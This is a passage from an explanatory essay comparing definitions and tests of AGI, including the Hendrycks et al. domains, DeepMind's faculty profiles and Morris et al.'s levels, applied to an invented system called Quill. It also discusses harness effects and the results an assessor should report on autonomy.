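The fourth column comes close to the necessity claim, since it suggests that full autonomy will probably require a very capable general system. But its entries are predictions, not measurements. According to the row on protein folding, a narrow system might also take the lead in one field, which fits the evidence from driverless cars.

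The two scales do not completely separate autonomy from generality. Morris and colleagues consider metacognitive abilities, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, essential to generality. A system that filled every gap in its instructions with a careless guess would therefore be less general on their first scale and harder to leave unsupervised.

### A definition based on psychological tests

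*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) grades AI on ten domains, none of which is autonomy. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The domains, each worth 10% of the total, are adapted from a theory that psychologists derived from more than a century of research on human mental tests. Four are mathematics, reading and writing, general knowledge, and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Three concern memory: holding information in mind, storing it for the long term, and retrieving it later. The other three are vision, hearing and speed.

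Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if it scores 100% on their assessment. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage. The researchers caution that the score measures mental abilities and does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

Planning is worth one point out of 100. The sample question asks for a 14-day trip to three cities, given the length of each stay, the available flights and the dates for meeting a friend. The question includes every requirement, so it tests planning but not the ability to work out missing requirements. Adaptation is worth another point. It uses a card-sorting test in which the player has to infer an unstated rule, and the only feedback is whether each choice was right. This is much closer to handling a partly specified task, and GPT-5 scored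 zero on it.

Long-term memory storage, which is worth ten points, has the strongest connection with unaided work. It includes remembering a user's preferences and corrections and applying them later without a reminder. If the owner explained last week why the fraud check matters, a worker with this ability won't need to hear it again before speeding up the checkout page.

An average can hide a missing ability, though. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system could earn nine points for speed and be unable to retain anything, and doubts that it would be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that adding up the scores lets exceptional performance in one domain compensate for having no ability in another.

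A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90%, which suggests that it is nearly AGI. Its geometric mean, found by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, is 0%, the same as for a system that can do nothing. The ten separate scores are a better guide to whether the system should be left in charge of a shop.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

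Burnell and colleagues avoid a single total by giving each system a profile. Eight of its ten parts are basic faculties:

- Perception is taking in information such as pictures, sounds and text.
- Generation is producing text, speech or actions, including mouse clicks.
- Attention is focusing on what matters for the task.
- Learning is acquiring knowledge and skills from experience or instruction.
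- Memory is storing information and retrieving it later.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing one's own abilities and limits, and monitoring one's own thinking.
- Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, for instance by planning or by resisting a habit.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties. Social cognition includes working out what other people believe and want.

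To build a profile, testers would give the system and a large group of people the same tasks, instructions and tools. The tasks should be private so that developers can't train on them, and independent reviewers should check the results. The system's position in each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

The comparison group is adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to be representative of the population. Morris and colleagues instead compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, which can change the result greatly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 adults are trained bookkeepers, and a system outscores everyone except those 20 on a test of financial knowledge. It would rank at the 98th percentile of the whole group but below every bookkeeper.

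Burnell and colleagues leave a system's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) out of the profile, such as how readily it takes risks. They also leave out how well it performs a particular job from beginning to end. They consider both essential for deciding whether to deploy a system, and don't think tests of separate faculties can replace a test of the actual work.

Yet the faculties include much of what task autonomy requires. Executive functions include planning, setting goals and maintaining them. Metacognition includes noticing one's own errors and judging how likely an action is to succeed. Memory includes remembering to do something at the right time, such as switching on the sale prices on Friday as promised. A system that was poor at all of these would probably need constant help.

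Filling gaps in a request depends on both a metacognitive ability to recognise that the request is too vague and a propensity to ask or guess. The distinction is useful because, in the experiments on vague instructions, a sentence of encouragement made some models ask far more questions. A profile of faculties could therefore show that a system can notice gaps, but not that it normally ignores them.

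High scores in every faculty wouldn't guarantee that a system could finish a long job. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with such jobs, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

### One system under six definitions

Suppose a company builds a system called Quill. In 45 of 50 kinds of office work, its answers to questions are better than those of 95% of skilled practitioners. But when testers give it tools and have it work alone on jobs that take a practitioner a day, it finishes only 10% of them, while practitioners finish 80%. Quill stops following some of the requirements, doesn't detect when a step has gone wrong, and retains nothing from previous days. The company lets it read files and draft replies, but a person has to approve anything else.

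Quill also gets full marks in nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, because their tests use short, well-scoped tasks.

| Definition | Verdict on Quill | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI | It can't finish most long jobs alone |
| OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" | Probably AGI | Its answers are excellent on most subjects |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Not AGI, but a powerful tool | It lacks autonomy |
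| Morris and colleagues | Expert AGI if most test tasks are questions; at best Emerging AGI if most are day-long jobs | The choice of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 90% of the way to AGI | It has no long-term memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues | Strong in most faculties, but probably below the median in memory, metacognition and executive functions | No single total |

Even if everyone who gives these verdicts agreed on every fact about Quill and predicted the same result for each new test, they would still disagree about whether a day-long job counts as a cognitive task, whether one missing ability rules out AGI, and whom to compare Quill with.

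Under most of the definitions, Quill's permissions don't affect whether it counts as AGI. If the company let it act without approval, it would still leave nine out of ten day-long jobs unfinished, so it still wouldn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Giving it a memory would make more difference, because its score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test would rise to 100%. Quill would then be AGI by their definition, even if it still lost track of long jobs for other reasons.

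In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests, or how efficiently a system learns. The evidence did not settle the claim under definitions based on economic value, which require showing that AI could replace workers.

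Aguilera Briones alone selected and scored the definitions, so someone else might sort them differently. But the exercise shows that a phrase like "better than a person" leaves out details such as which people, which tasks and what conditions. A claim that AGI has arrived is also partly specified, and whoever evaluates it has to supply those details.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that people fill these gaps according to what they value. Calling something "intelligent", like calling it "healthy", both describes it and expresses approval, so choosing the tasks for a definition means deciding which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter favours paid work over bringing up one's own children. Morris and colleagues also make a judgment about what matters when they exclude physical tasks.

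Some definitions suit a purpose better than others, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. A shop owner who wants to go on holiday needs to know whether Quill can manage alone, so the definition in OpenAI's charter is roughly the right one for that purpose. A psychologist comparing Quill's abilities with a person's would learn more from the ten faculties, but that assessment shouldn't be used to answer the owner's question.

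### Assessing the model or the model with its harness

Quill's owners could improve its results without changing the model, for example by giving it a file for notes and a program that checks its work after every step. If Quill then finished 55% of its day-long jobs instead of 10%, one could say either that Quill had become more capable or that it was the same model with better equipment.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't reveal how their products work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. A test of the model alone also wouldn't show how the product performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain has specialised parts too, and people are tested with those parts intact.

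They acknowledge the drawback that the same model would seem more or less intelligent depending on its harness. This is like concluding that a calculator makes people more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its search ability rather than its memory.

Reynolds has a similar worry about memory. Many models can't retain anything between sessions, but they can appear to if the harness looks up old conversations or fits them into a very long input. This may serve the shop's owner as well as memory would, provided the harness finds the right conversation, but it doesn't show that the model can learn.

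GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, and the difference shows how much its performance depended on the harness. It is usually best to report both results in such cases.

How widely a harness helps also matters. Suppose the shop's programmers wrote Quill's checking program with 200 rules about the shop's products and customers. The programmers have then filled many of the gaps in Quill's work themselves. If Quill moves to a dental practice with the same harness and its success rate falls from 55% to 12%, most of the improvement came from those rules. If it stays near 50%, the harness is more like a notebook, which helps its user with almost any job. Testing the unchanged harness on unfamiliar work can distinguish these cases even when the assessor can't see inside the system.

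Who writes the instructions can also affect the result. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 at the "Expert" level but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. A test in which specialists write every prompt may therefore overestimate how well a system handles a shop owner's casual request.

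### Strange intelligence

A person who answered questions as well as Quill but couldn't finish a day's work would be very unusual, though this combination may be quite ordinary in a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses "strange intelligence". They expect AI systems to keep having it because these systems are built so differently from people.

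Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. They conclude that any ranking of all intelligent beings on a single scale will depend on arbitrary choices.

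Suppose, for example, that Quill scores 95 for answering questions and 10 for working alone, while a new employee scores 50 and 60.

| Weight given to answers and to unaided work | Quill | New employee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 52.5 | 55 |
| 60% and 40% | 61 | 54 |

The employee scores higher than Quill with equal weights, but Quill scores clearly higher when answers count for slightly more. Neither set of weights is obviously right.

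Chilson and Schwitzgebel use this view to reinterpret some well-known failures. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers making these mistakes were responding consistently to real features of the images that people couldn't see. This finding challenges critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that the classifier never understood what it was looking at. People also make absurd mistakes when looking at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

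So a single bizarre failure, or success at one kind of task such as an IQ test, is weak evidence about whether a system has general intelligence. By the same reasoning, Quill's failure at day-long jobs is weak evidence about the range of questions it can answer.

Morris and colleagues write that a tester need only find tasks that people can typically do and a system can't to show that the system isn't AGI at a given level. But they also expect the pass mark for an AGI test to be below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. If so, a few failures can't show that a system isn't AGI at that level, and the tester has to estimate how common failures are.

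Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest for isolated mistakes, such as their example of confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, which matters in very few jobs. But losing sight of the goal matters in almost any long job, so it is good evidence of how a system will do at other long jobs.

Researchers can also measure how well one result predicts another. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between language-model benchmarks, so a model's ranking on one typically accounts for about half of the variation in its ranking on another ($0.73^2 \approx 0.53$). The general improvement of models over time inflates this correlation. In the video-game competition that Hernández-Orallo analysed, the average correlation was 0.11, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation. Success at one task is therefore moderately good evidence of how a language model similar to those already tested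 will perform on others, but it might be almost no evidence for an unfamiliar kind of machine.

### What an assessor should report

An assessor can avoid much of the argument over definitions by reporting several results separately. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that developers document the mixture of levels at which a system performs. Five results matter most for judging autonomy and general intelligence. The last column of the table gives invented results for Quill.

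| Result | How to obtain it | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Test many kinds of work, including some that the developer didn't prepare for, and list where the system reaches a stated standard | Answers questions well in 45 of 50 kinds of office work |
| Difficulty | Make the tasks in each kind of work harder until the system fails half of them | Fails half only when the questions defeat 19 in 20 practitioners |
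| Unaided completion | Turn off approval requirements in a safe copy of the workplace and count the jobs that the system finishes alone | Finishes 10% of day-long jobs |
| Handling of gaps | Give the same jobs with full and with partial instructions, and record which gaps the system fills correctly, asks about or gets wrong | Finishes 50% of one-hour jobs with full instructions and 20% with partial ones |
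| Permissions | List what the system may do without a person's approval | May read files and draft replies |

The entry for breadth should name the kinds of work, because a score like "45 out of 50" doesn't show whether the five failures include the only kind the owner needs.

When assessing whether a system completed a task unaided, the assessor should also describe any help people gave, because a single figure for "human intervention" would combine corrections and explanations with simpler help such as entering a password.

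Testing how a system handles missing details requires two rounds, one with ordinary instructions and one that encourages it to ask questions. If it asks good questions only in the second round, the owner may be able to fix the problem by adding a sentence to its instructions. If it still can't tell which details are missing, it will need fuller instructions or closer supervision.

Every result should include the model, the harness and the date. The date is especially important for permissions, because the company could let Quill send emails and spend money tomorrow without improving its ability to do either.
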